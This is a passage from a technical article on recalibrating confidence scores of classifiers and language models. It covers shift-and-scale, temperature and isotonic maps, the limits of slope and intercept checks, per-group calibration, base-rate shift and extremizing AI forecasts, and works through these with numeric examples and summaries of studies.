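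A fixed cut-off of 0.5 hides the difference in quality between the uncorrected head and the stated confidence. At that cut-off, the head has an F1 score of 0.84 and the stated confidence has 0.90. F1 combines the accuracy of the accepted answers with the share of correct answers accepted. The stated confidence scores higher only because nearly every answer passes the cut-off, including 91% of the wrong ones. Accepting every answer would give 0.89.

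The stated confidence takes only eight distinct values, and most answers share one of them. This leaves few thresholds to choose from, and none gives 90% accuracy. The second call has the same problem, with 13 values. Its AUC is close to Laya's, but at 90% accuracy a system could accept only 0.5% of answers using the second call, compared with 57.3% using Laya. The AUC averages over all pairs of answers, whereas meeting a strict accuracy target depends on the answers with the highest scores.

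At 95% accuracy, the head would leave 38% of the answers for people to check, and 43% of those would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Choosing the thresholds on separate data hardly changed its coverage. But the comparison used only one small model and almost entirely one kind of question. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the AUC was 0.62 for the head and 0.66 for the second call, and that is too few questions to tell which is better.

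### Eleven small models with 200 fitting questions each

Shen's study covers more models, eleven from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used the confidence these models stated on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each of the 22 pairs of model and task had 200 questions for fitting. The test sets had 617 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,271 from ARC-Challenge.

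Recalibration often cut the ECE dramatically, to as little as 0.02, although the AUC lay between 0.47 and 0.66 in every pair. Six of the 22 pairs show the range:

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUC | Answered at certified 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, science | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 | none |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 | none |
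| Gemma3-12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 | 43.6% |

The smallest Qwen model is close to the uninformative case. It was right on a third of the science questions, and recalibration lowered its scores to about that level, but they still hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all 22 pairs. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range, not because they were better at recognising their own mistakes. Recalibration slightly raised the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, from 0.023 to 0.033, although Shen writes that it improved every pair. A map fitted on 200 cases can easily cause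 such a rise when the scores are already nearly calibrated.

Five of the 22 AUCs were below 0.5, but every fitted scale was positive. The lowest, 0.468, is within about 1.5 standard errors of 0.5, so there is little evidence of a real reversal in any pair.

Temperature scaling did much worse on the weakest models, as the earlier proof predicts for models that are usually wrong but always more than 50% confident. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the proof shows that no temperature can bring ECE below 0.276. The best temperature lowered it from 0.631 to 0.283, while a shift and a scale lowered it to 0.060. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse when a model states only a few round probabilities. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), it raised one model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.144, while a shift and a scale cut it to 0.007.

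Isotonic recalibration gave ECEs similar to those of the shift-and-scale map, but it merged many of the scores, while the shift-and-scale map kept every confidence level distinct. The models used 20.2 distinct levels on average, and isotonic recalibration reduced that to 5.3. In the worst cases it left a single level, so the only choices were to accept every answer or none.

Shen then tested whether each model could safely answer some questions alone. The procedure looks for the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted answers is below 20% with 95% confidence, allowing for the number of thresholds tried. It found such a threshold for three pairs, and for none when the limit was 10%.

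These counts depend on overall error rates and the size of the fitting sets as well as on discrimination. Two of the three certified pairs had error rates of 8% and 12% over all questions, so they could stay under 20% with almost no help from their confidence scores. Only the third, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, depended on how the scores ranked its answers. It was wrong on 21.5% of all questions, but on 14.2% of the 43.6% it would have answered. The small fitting sets explain part of the failure at 10%. A model that gets 16 of 200 questions wrong has an error rate of 8%, but the upper confidence limit is about 12% even before the allowance for trying several thresholds.

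The models in both studies are small, and stated confidence is more useful in some stronger ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that reason at length before answering. The models' stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities.

### Recalibration as a diagnosis

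A poor Brier score can result from a bad probability scale, a bad ranking or both. Recalibration helps to separate the two. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) fits a simple recalibration map and uses the drop in loss to estimate miscalibration. It uses the remaining loss to estimate how well the scores distinguish the outcomes.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models on 6,000 biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that a given drug raises a given gene's activity in a given cancer cell line. The models read up to 16 related experimental results and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, and always stating 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25.

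Four of the models had no special training for the task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. The other three, called Ibis0, were versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to give good probabilities. Within each of three biological fields, the team fitted a shift and a scale on half the hypotheses and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves.

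| Model | AUC | Brier before | Brier after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.078 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.001 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.001 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.007 |

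The probabilities from all four untrained models were worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 before recalibration and better than it afterward. The models had ranked the hypotheses reasonably well but put the probabilities on the wrong scale.

Before recalibration, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.107 above the recalibrated classifier's 0.171. Recalibration removed 0.078 of that gap, or 73%, and the remaining 0.029 is almost entirely a difference in ranking. Qwen3 without reasoning started 0.163 above the classifier, and the scale accounted for 63% of that gap. Better probabilities alone would bring GPT-5.6 Sol level with the reasoning version of Ibis0, but to match the classifier, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would have to get better at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

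Separating miscalibration from poor ranking this way works only as well as a shift and a scale can correct the miscalibration. Any miscalibration they leave behind looks like poor ranking. Here that leftover was small, with a reliability error of at most 0.004 after recalibration. The method also needs known outcomes from the same field, so Igoe and colleagues treat it as a measurement, not as a substitute for training.

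### What does improve discrimination

Better discrimination requires information that the original score leaves out. Sometimes that information is already in the model. The hidden-state head had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.57 for the confidence stated by the same language model. Even classifiers that used only the text reached 0.80, which is useful when a company does not expose its model's internal states.

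Asking a model the same question again also gives information about whether its answer is right. Del and colleagues averaged the stated confidence with the share of sampled answers that agreed. With two samples, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.84 in mathematics, from 0.74 to 0.80 in other sciences and from 0.69 to 0.75 in the humanities. In each area, this worked better than averaging the stated confidence over eight samples. The method requires a second full round of reasoning for every question.

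Training can change the ranking itself. Igoe and colleagues raised the AUC of Qwen3, run without reasoning, from 0.66 to 0.77 by rewarding good Brier scores, and to 0.82 by replacing its written probability with a trained output. They used 32,000 hypotheses from each field. Berta and colleagues suggest an improvement that takes less compute, for networks that train in many passes over the data. They stop training when the loss *after* recalibration is lowest, then recalibrate, because calibration and discrimination are usually best at different points in training.

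Recalibration can improve the ranking if the map uses something besides the score, because the invariance proof assumes one map for all cases. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, note that a separate map for each group can change the AUC of the groups combined. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6, equally often, to patients in two hospitals:

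| Score | Frequency in hospital A | Frequency in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, the pooled AUC is 0.55. Correcting each hospital's scores separately raises it to 0.83. This doesn't change the order of patients within each hospital, so the whole gain comes from knowing which hospital a patient is in. Recalibration changed the AUCs of Igoe and colleagues by up to 0.003 for the same reason, because they used a different map for each half of the data.

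Two recent methods apply this idea. *CaliPPer* (2026), for models that predict molecular binding, lets a and b depend on how far a new sample is from known data, so samples with equal scores can get different probabilities. *MLPlatt* (2026) corrects the scores of products in online shopping listings, using the context of each listing as well as the score. Its overall AUC was 0.635, against 0.567 for Platt scaling, but a measure of the ranking within listings stayed at 0.508, so a shopper looking at one page would see the products in the same order.

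Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which studies classifiers that can decline to answer. They compare each classifier with a perfect ranker that accepts all of the classifier's correct answers before any wrong one. Order-preserving recalibration did little to close the gap, and methods that used more features of the input did better. But part of the gap can be impossible to close. If the outcome is partly random given everything anyone could measure, as the result of a hockey game may be, even the best classifier will have a modest AUC.

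Improving the ranking usually takes far more work than correcting the scale. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty from outside, about 100 labelled answers were enough to cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but they did not improve the AUC. Recalibration is therefore well worth doing when a score ranks well but is badly calibrated. When the ranking is poor, working on the inputs or training is a better use of effort.

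### Uses for weak but calibrated scores

Calibrating a weak score can still be worthwhile because, Shen argues, it gives thresholds a meaning. If a system accepts only answers with calibrated scores of at least 0.9, then on average at least 90% of the accepted answers will be correct, so users can choose a threshold based on the risk they are willing to take. With uncalibrated scores, they have to check outcomes at many possible thresholds to find a safe one.

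Calibrated scores also let us compare the expected cost of acting on an answer with the cost of checking it. Suppose checking an answer costs $2 and acting on a wrong one costs $20. Acting on an answer that has probability q of being right has an expected cost of $20(1 − q), which is below $2 only when q is above 90%. Suppose also that a model is right 80% of the time but scores every answer at 95%. Someone who trusted those scores would act on every answer, at an average cost of $4 each. Recalibration changes every score to 80%, so they would check every answer instead, at a cost of $2 each.

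The recalibrated score is still useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but recalibration has halved the cost because the scores now show that no answer is safe to act on unchecked. A better ranking would reduce the cost further. With the hidden-state head, a system could act on 62% of the answers with 95% accuracy and send the rest for checking, which would bring the average cost to about 1.4.

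## Miscalibration that a straight line or a monotone curve cannot remove

A shift and a scale may not calibrate a score, even one that ranks cases well. In log-odds, the true frequencies may rise with the score along a curve instead of a straight line, or they may fall as the score rises over part of the range. The same score may also correspond to different frequencies in different groups of cases, and then no function of the score alone is correct for every group.

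### A rising curve with a bend

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9 to 100 cases each. The event happens in 15% of the cases at each of the two lower scores and in 85% at each of the two higher ones. Every score is wrong by 5 or 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.075. Yet the maximum-likelihood fit is exactly a = 1 and b = 0, so the map corrects nothing. The two score equations confirm this:

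| Score | Log-odds | Expected positives | Actual positives | Error | Log-odds × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 11 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 25 | 15 | 10 | −11 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 75 | 85 | −10 | −11 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are zero, and because the log loss is convex, every other a and b gives a higher loss. The terms cancel exactly because the log-odds at 0.1 are twice those at 0.25 (the odds are 1/9 and 1/3, and 1/9 is the square of 1/3), while the errors at 0.1 are half as large.

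The likelihood-ratio test gives these scores a p-value of 1, and Guthrie and Franck's method gives them a posterior probability of calibration of 400/401, the highest it can return for 400 cases. A million cases in the same proportions would still give a p-value of 1. Comparing expected and actual positives at each score detects the miscalibration, with a chi-squared statistic of 16.2 on four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.003. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the best-known test of this kind, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, partly because it divides patients into artificial risk groups. That objection doesn't apply here because the classifier gives only four different scores.

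Beta calibration and the squared log-odds term each add a third parameter to the map, but in this example both methods return the original scores, because the errors also sum to zero when each is multiplied by log p, by log(1 − p) or by the square of the log-odds. Isotonic recalibration corrects the scores completely. The observed rates never fall as the score rises, so it pools nothing and returns those rates, 0.15 and 0.85. This reduces the total log loss from 177.5 to 169.1.

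A shift and a scale can miss other patterns of error too. calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, a guide to a software package for measuring calibration, describes scores that are too high at both ends and too low in the middle. True rates of 0.05, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85 for the same four scores have this pattern, and the fit is again a = 1 and b = 0. A squared term does help here, because the errors no longer cancel when multiplied by the square of the log-odds.

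### A curve that turns back

The next example has the same four scores, but the observed rates are 0.18, 0.09, 0.91 and 0.82. Cases at 0.1 turn out positive twice as often as cases at 0.25, and cases at 0.9 turn out positive less often than cases at 0.75. The errors are −8, 16, −16 and 8 cases, which is 1.6 times the errors in the previous example, so both score equations hold and the fit again leaves the scores unchanged.

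| Score | Observed rate | After shift and scale | After isotonic | Error left by isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.135 | −0.045 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.865 | −0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.045 |

Isotonic recalibration cannot fit a falling curve, so it pools each pair of neighbouring scores and gives both the same rate. This lowers the total log loss from 177.5 to 158.3, which is most of the possible improvement, since giving each score its own observed rate would lower it to 154.8.

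The corrected scores also look perfect on a reliability diagram, because 27 of the 200 cases that now have a score of 0.135 are positive. Detecting the 4.5-point errors requires the original scores, because pooling gave the cases at 9% and those at 18% the same score.

A reversal like this often has a cause outside the score. Unequal variances in the two classes can produce one, as the derivation for normal distributions showed, and so can missing data. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients at 0.1 never had a key blood test, and that the classifier treats a missing result as a normal one. If 14 of these 20 have the disease, the other 80 include only 4 positive cases, a rate of 5%. This is below the 9% at 0.25, so the reversal at the low end disappears among patients with complete data. It is better to handle the missing tests separately than to build the reversal into the map for everyone.

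### Why a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 prove so little

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level implies the ones below it, as Mishra and colleagues note, but not the ones above it. In both four-score examples, the mean score equals the event rate and the fitted slope and intercept are 1 and 0, so the scores have mean and weak calibration. They lack moderate calibration because no score matches the event rate observed at that score.

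Each distinct score can have its own error, but the score equations impose only two conditions on these errors. With four distinct scores, the errors can therefore vary in two independent ways without changing the fit. With 100 distinct scores, they can vary in 98 independent ways.

calzone reports simulations in which the scores were calibrated. With 1,000 cases, a test of the slope gave a false alarm 3.9% of the time and a test of the intercept 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. These results support trusting the tests when they reject calibration, but they don't measure how often the tests miss a bend.

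Checking moderate calibration requires a flexible curve of observed frequency against score. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for such a curve. They consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept when there are fewer. That is reasonable as long as readers don't treat those two numbers as evidence about the curve's shape.

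Isotonic recalibration gives the second four-score example moderate calibration but not strong calibration, which must hold for every kind of patient. It still assigns 0.135 both to patients with a 9% rate and to patients with an 18% rate. Scores that were never recalibrated can have the same problem.

### One score, different frequencies

Suppose a language model answers equal numbers of arithmetic and history questions, and in each subject it gives half its answers a confidence of 0.3 and the other half 0.7.

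| Score | Correct in arithmetic | Correct in history | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The pooled scores are perfectly calibrated, but within each subject every score is off by 10 points. A user who accepts answers that are at least 65% likely to be right would accept arithmetic answers scored 0.7, although only 60% of them are correct. No function of the score alone, including isotonic recalibration, can fix this, because the same score has to go down for arithmetic and up for history.

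*Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against mistaking a calibrated score for the true probability of a case, because the score is an average of the true probabilities of all the cases that share it. The paper gives an example of a calibrated classifier that makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions but assigns every case the wrong probability. If subject is all that matters beyond the score, the example above is also such a classifier, since each score is on the same side of one half as the true probabilities of its cases.

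The loss from this averaging is the *grouping loss*. For the Brier score, it is the mean squared difference between each case's true probability and the average true probability of cases with the same score. In the example it is 0.1² = 0.01, so correcting each subject separately would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. True probabilities are usually unknown, so *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates a lower bound for language models from how much error rates differ among subgroups with the same score. The estimate is a lower bound because each subgroup may still mix easy and hard cases.

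A malnutrition model in use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York showed large differences in calibration between groups of patients. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, compared its scores with dietitians' assessments. The slope was 1.40 for men and 1.42 for women, but the intercepts were −0.88 and −1.49. If these are applied as a scale and a shift on the log-odds, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.29 for a man and 0.18 for a woman. The intercepts for Black and White patients were closer, at −1.07 and −1.17, but the slopes differed more, at 1.43 and 1.29. Discrimination did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the problem.

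After recalibration, the intercepts in 17,278 later patients were 0 for men and −0.11 for women. A single map could not have reduced the gap this much, because it gives a man and a woman with equal scores the same new score and leaves a difference of about 0.6 in their true log-odds. Either men and women had different maps, or the difference had shrunk by itself in the later patients. Liou and colleagues also found that the recalibrated model detected only 27% of malnourished women, so a hospital would have to lower its cut-off along with the scores.

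### Telling the problems apart in a plot

The most useful plot has the log-odds of the score on the horizontal axis and the log-odds of the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Miscalibration that a shift and a scale can remove appears as a straight line off the diagonal. The first four-score example appears as two flat steps, at −1.73 and 1.73, which cross the diagonal three times. If the curve bends or has steps but never falls, the appropriate correction is isotonic recalibration or a more flexible smooth map.

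In the second example, the curve falls from −1.52 to −2.31, jumps to 2.31 and drops back to 1.52. The first drop, from 18 positives in 100 to 9 in 100, is 1.9 standard errors and could be chance, so a falling stretch needs confidence intervals before anyone acts on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, you need about 220 cases at each of the two scores. Bins where every case has the same outcome have infinite log-odds, so an ordinary reliability diagram is safer for sparse data.

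A single calibration curve for all the cases cannot reveal differences between groups. In the arithmetic and history example, that curve lies exactly on the diagonal. The separate curves for the two subjects run nearly parallel, with history above the diagonal and arithmetic below it. Parallel curves suggest that each group needs its own shift, and curves that cross or fan out suggest that the groups need different scales as well.

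The analyst has to know which groups to define. Searching through many groups will turn up differences by chance, since the observed rate in a group of 50 cases with a true rate of 0.7 has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Any group found this way needs confirmation on other cases.

### A shift for each source

If the group curves are parallel, one scale can serve everyone. In the arithmetic and history example, a shared scale of 1.06 with shifts of −0.49 for arithmetic and 0.49 for history corrects all four rates. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, applied this idea to a system in which a language model searches the web and forecasts events. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on nine sources, including prediction markets, stock prices and a database of armed conflicts. The map, which Murphy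 calls hierarchical Platt scaling, is

logit(q) = a · logit(p) + b + δₛ

where δₛ is an extra shift for source s. The fit adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared δₛ to the total log loss. This is equivalent to a normal prior on each δₛ, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Small sources need the penalty. One forecasting platform contributed ten questions, all of which resolved "no", and without a penalty its shift would run to minus infinity.

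Question sources differ so much in their base rates that a single map can make some forecasts worse. Conflict questions about tenfold spikes in violence almost never resolve "yes", while stock questions resolve "yes" 58% of the time. If overconfident stock forecasts lead to a scale of 0.5, a correct forecast of 0.01 for a spike becomes 0.09. An extra shift of −2.30 for conflict questions restores it to 0.01.

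An early version of the paper reported that per-source shifts clearly helped a model that forecast without searching. It measured this with the Brier Index, and a higher score on that index is poor evidence of better calibration. The index was 100 times the average of 1 − |p − y|, so exaggerated forecasts can score higher. When an event has a 90% chance, stating 0.9 scores 82 on average and stating 1 scores 90. A single map changed the model's score from 74.7 to 74.5, and per-source shifts raised it to 78.2. The full system scored 81.0 with no correction, 83.1 with a single map and 83.5 with per-source shifts.

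The revised version bases the index on the mean Brier score, and the benefit is much smaller. For Gemini 3.1 Pro there was no clear overall improvement. For Kimi K2.5, per-source shifts gained 0.98 and 1.80 points in two comparisons, against 0.72 and 1.48 with an ordinary shift and scale. Even these gains may be too high, because the 791 outcomes came from only 355 distinct questions, many with several resolution dates, and the cross-validation left out one outcome at a time. Murphy acknowledges that other dates for the same question could remain in the fitting data.

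Source may also be the wrong way to group questions. The Wikipedia questions include ones about new vaccines, which essentially never resolve "yes", and ones about swimming records, which resolve "yes" 99% of the time. With a scale of 0.5, the shift that keeps a forecast of 0.01 at 0.01 moves a forecast of 0.99 to 0.5.

### A map for each cluster of tasks

An algorithm can choose the groups instead. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested this on 14 open language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models repaired bugs, repaired security vulnerabilities and revised code in response to reviewers' comments. The confidence score was the lowest probability the model gave to any token (word fragment) in its answer, which worked better than averages over the whole answer.

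The method, local Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. A separate model turns each task and answer into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples in the fitting set, using these numbers and the confidence score.
3. Each cluster gets its own two-number map.
4. A new answer gets the map of its nearest cluster. If it resembles none of them, it gets the map for all cases or keeps its original score.

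This most often produced seven clusters for bugs, four for vulnerabilities and five for review comments. The table gives the range of ECE across models.

| Task and measure of success | ECE, one map | ECE, separate maps | Largest drop for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match with the reference fix | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.04 |
| Vulnerabilities, passes the security checks | 0.03–0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.03 |
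| Review comments, exact match | 0.06–0.21 | 0.06–0.16 | 0.11 |
| Review comments, any net progress | 0.09–0.26 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.16 |

The improvement on review comments is large, and the Brier score improves too, dropping from 0.27 to 0.22 for CodeLlama-7B on the net-progress measure. The relation between confidence and success plausibly varies more for review comments, because reviewers ask for all kinds of changes, while the bugs and vulnerabilities come from fixed lists of rules.

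But the comparison favours the clusters. Lin and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of settings for each set of clusters and reported the one that scored best on the calibration measures, whereas the single map had no such settings. They also put raw probabilities instead of log-odds into Platt's formula, which gave the single map the wrong shape.

The single map may also have failed for a reason unrelated to groups. In the review task, the test examples differed visibly from the fitting set, and the best setting usually left unfamiliar answers uncorrected. Using one temperature for all cases sometimes worked as well as using separate Platt maps. For CodeLlama-70B on exact matches, it gave an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.10 and 0.22 for separate Platt maps and 0.21 and 0.25 for a single Platt map. For that model, the clusters may mostly have corrected errors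 introduced by a badly fitting map. Temperature scaling isn't a general substitute, because it did much worse on several of the other tasks.

### Bins, splines and their appetite for data

When the curve for all cases bends or turns back, the analyst can also use a more flexible map. The obvious extension of the straight line adds higher powers of the log-odds, but it can produce badly wrong probabilities. With a cubed term, the map fits all four rates in the first four-score example exactly, but it turns a new score of 0.95 into 0.46 and one of 0.99 into 0.000003.

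A spline avoids this by joining polynomial pieces at points called knots. A *natural* cubic spline is straight beyond the outermost knots, so the curve doesn't get steeper and steeper at extreme scores. The fit is still a logistic regression, with several functions of the log-odds as predictors. With four knots, the spline has four numbers to fit, two more than a shift and a scale, and the extra two add about 1/n to the average log loss on new cases. With 400 cases that is 0.0025, while leaving the bend in the first example uncorrected adds 0.021. An ordinary spline can also fit a curve that changes direction, but it can fit noise just as easily.

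Binning does not require the corrected scores to rise with the original scores, so with one bin for each score, it would correct both four-score examples. Estimating a frequency near 15% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 cases, so ten such bins need about 2,000. If two neighbouring bins have the same true rate, the bin with the higher original scores will have the lower observed rate about half the time.

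Whether to allow a reversal depends on its size. Pooling two neighbouring scores halves the variance of the estimate but ignores the difference between them. For the reversal from 18% to 9%, separate frequencies are more accurate on average once each score has about 30 cases. For a reversal of 3 points, each score needs about 260 cases. Isotonic recalibration is therefore often the better choice even when the true curve dips slightly.

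### Is a map that reorders cases still recalibration?

Mishra and colleagues use "recalibration" only for maps that never reverse the order of the scores. They assume that risk does not fall as the score rises, and write that a score without this property would probably not be worth recalibrating. Machine learning researchers commonly use the word more broadly. Lin and colleagues, for example, list binning as a standard recalibration method, although it can reorder cases.

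The stricter definition is useful in practice because readers can assume that the original model's ranking still holds. A map that reorders cases can change the AUC and which patients are selected at a given capacity, so both need testing again. In the second four-score example, replacing each score with its observed rate raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.89.

The stricter definition can also rule out a better decision. Mishra and colleagues prove that, when risk rises with the score, the order-preserving versions of the score that are most useful for deciding treatment are those calibrated at the treatment threshold. The proof does not cover scores for which risk sometimes falls as the score rises. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is above 15%. In the second example, they should treat patients with a score of 0.1, whose risk is 18%, but not those with a score of 0.25, whose risk is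 9%. No cut-off on the original score selects the first group without the second, and isotonic recalibration assigns both a risk of 13.5%, so neither is treated. Treating the patients at 0.1 would mean treating 18 people with the disease and 82 without it. A 15% threshold implies that a needless treatment does 0.18 times as much harm as a needed one does good, so the net benefit equals that of 3.5 needed treatments.

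That gain is real only if the reversal is real. A map that assigns higher risk to patients with lower scores is hard to defend to a doctor without a reason, such as the missing blood tests. When the reason is known, a separate correction for the affected patients is easier to explain and check than a non-monotone curve applied to everyone. When no reason is known, the reversal should at least recur in cases not used to find it.

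## Applying a fitted map to new data

The values of a and b are fitted to one set of cases, so the map can be wrong for new cases from another hospital, year or subject. If only the base rate has changed, adjusting only the shift corrects the map exactly.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the share of positive cases moves from r to s, but positive cases still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do negative cases. This is roughly what happens when a disease becomes more common and its symptoms stay the same. Write f₁(x) and f₀(x) for the densities of log-odds x among positive and negative cases. By Bayes' rule, the true odds at x used to be

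r/(1 − r) · f₁(x)/f₀(x)

and are now

s/(1 − s) · f₁(x)/f₀(x)

The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is the same in both lines. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

new true log-odds = old true log-odds + logit(s) − logit(r)

If the base rate changes from r to s but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, a map with scale a and shift b keeps its scale, and its shift becomes b + logit(s) − logit(r). For example, if the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the shift falls by 2.20 and a calibrated probability of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

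An example with 1,000 cases shows why the drop is so large. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and 0.1 to the remaining cases.

| Base rate | Positives at 0.9 | Negatives at 0.9 | Frequency at 0.9 | Frequency at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

The classifier separates the two groups as well as before, so its AUC doesn't change, but there are far more negatives that can produce false alarms.

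The formula requires the old base rate, but it is easy to use the mean uncorrected score by mistake. In the second row, that mean is 0.244 and the observed rate is 0.1, so the mistake would shift the log-odds by logit(0.1) − logit(0.244) = −1.07, about half the correct amount. Refitting b by maximum likelihood, with a held at 1, gives the full −2.20.

The same formula helps when an analyst has balanced the fitting set by discarding most of the negatives. Then r is 0.5, and s is the rate in practice.

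Sometimes new scores arrive long before any outcomes. In the example, 18% of the new cases have a score of 0.9. If positives still get that score 90% of the time and negatives 10%, then the share of positives, s, satisfies 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.18, which gives s = 0.1. But the new group may instead contain fewer high-risk cases, with every score still calibrated. The base rate would then be 0.244, and the map would need no change. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, so outcomes are needed to determine whether the right shift is −2.20 or 0.

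### Changes that need more than a new shift

By the earlier formulas for normal distributions, the correct scale a falls when the class means move closer together or the spread within the classes grows. If the spread changes in only one class, the correct map is no longer a straight line.

Gupta and Ramdas simulated three kinds of drift, each over 6,000 cases, with a classifier trained on the first 1,000. The three kinds need quite different corrections.

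In one simulation, only the base rate changed, falling from 95% to 5%. The training cases were 87.5% positive on average, so by the end the right correction was a shift of about −4.9 with the scale still at 1.

In another case, the inputs kept the same distribution but gradually stopped predicting the outcome. Events that had happened 10% or 90% of the time drifted towards 50%. Once scores of 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7, the right map has scale a = 0.39 and shift b = 0, so changing only the shift would not help.

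In the third simulation, which has the repeating pattern, refitting eventually reversed the classifier's predictions. Before that, the classifier's scores were out of step with the pattern but not yet opposite to it. The scores no longer ranked cases by how likely they were to be positive, so the map could do little except pull the predictions into a narrow range between 0.2 and 0.4.

### A fixed multiplier for AI forecasts

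Forecasting systems built on language models are a hard test of whether a fitted map carries over, because the questions, models and prompts keep changing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents, running on OpenAI's o3, search the news and forecast the same event separately. A supervisor agent searches further on the points where they disagree and produces one probability. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of that probability by √3, about 1.73, with no shift. On ForecastBench, it did about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

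The multiplier corrects for language models' tendency to hedge towards one half, which Alur and colleagues think probably comes from training on human feedback. In one of their examples, a model forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated a chance above 99% that the record would survive a typical week, allowed for the approaching Olympics, and then subtracted another percentage point "to hedge", ending at 97%. The multiplier raises this to 99.8%.

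Their other example is weaker. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, and its output included a base rate of about 61% for such rises. The index rose, but a single rise is no evidence that 60% was too low.

Forecasting researchers call this kind of correction extremizing, and they developed it for pooling several people's forecasts. The usual formula averages the log-odds of n forecasts and multiplies the average by a number d:

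logit(q) = d · (1/n) Σᵢ logit(pᵢ)

Averaging log-odds gives a pooled forecast whose odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds. Alur and colleagues show that multiplying the averaged log-odds by d is the shift-and-scale map with a = d and b = 0.

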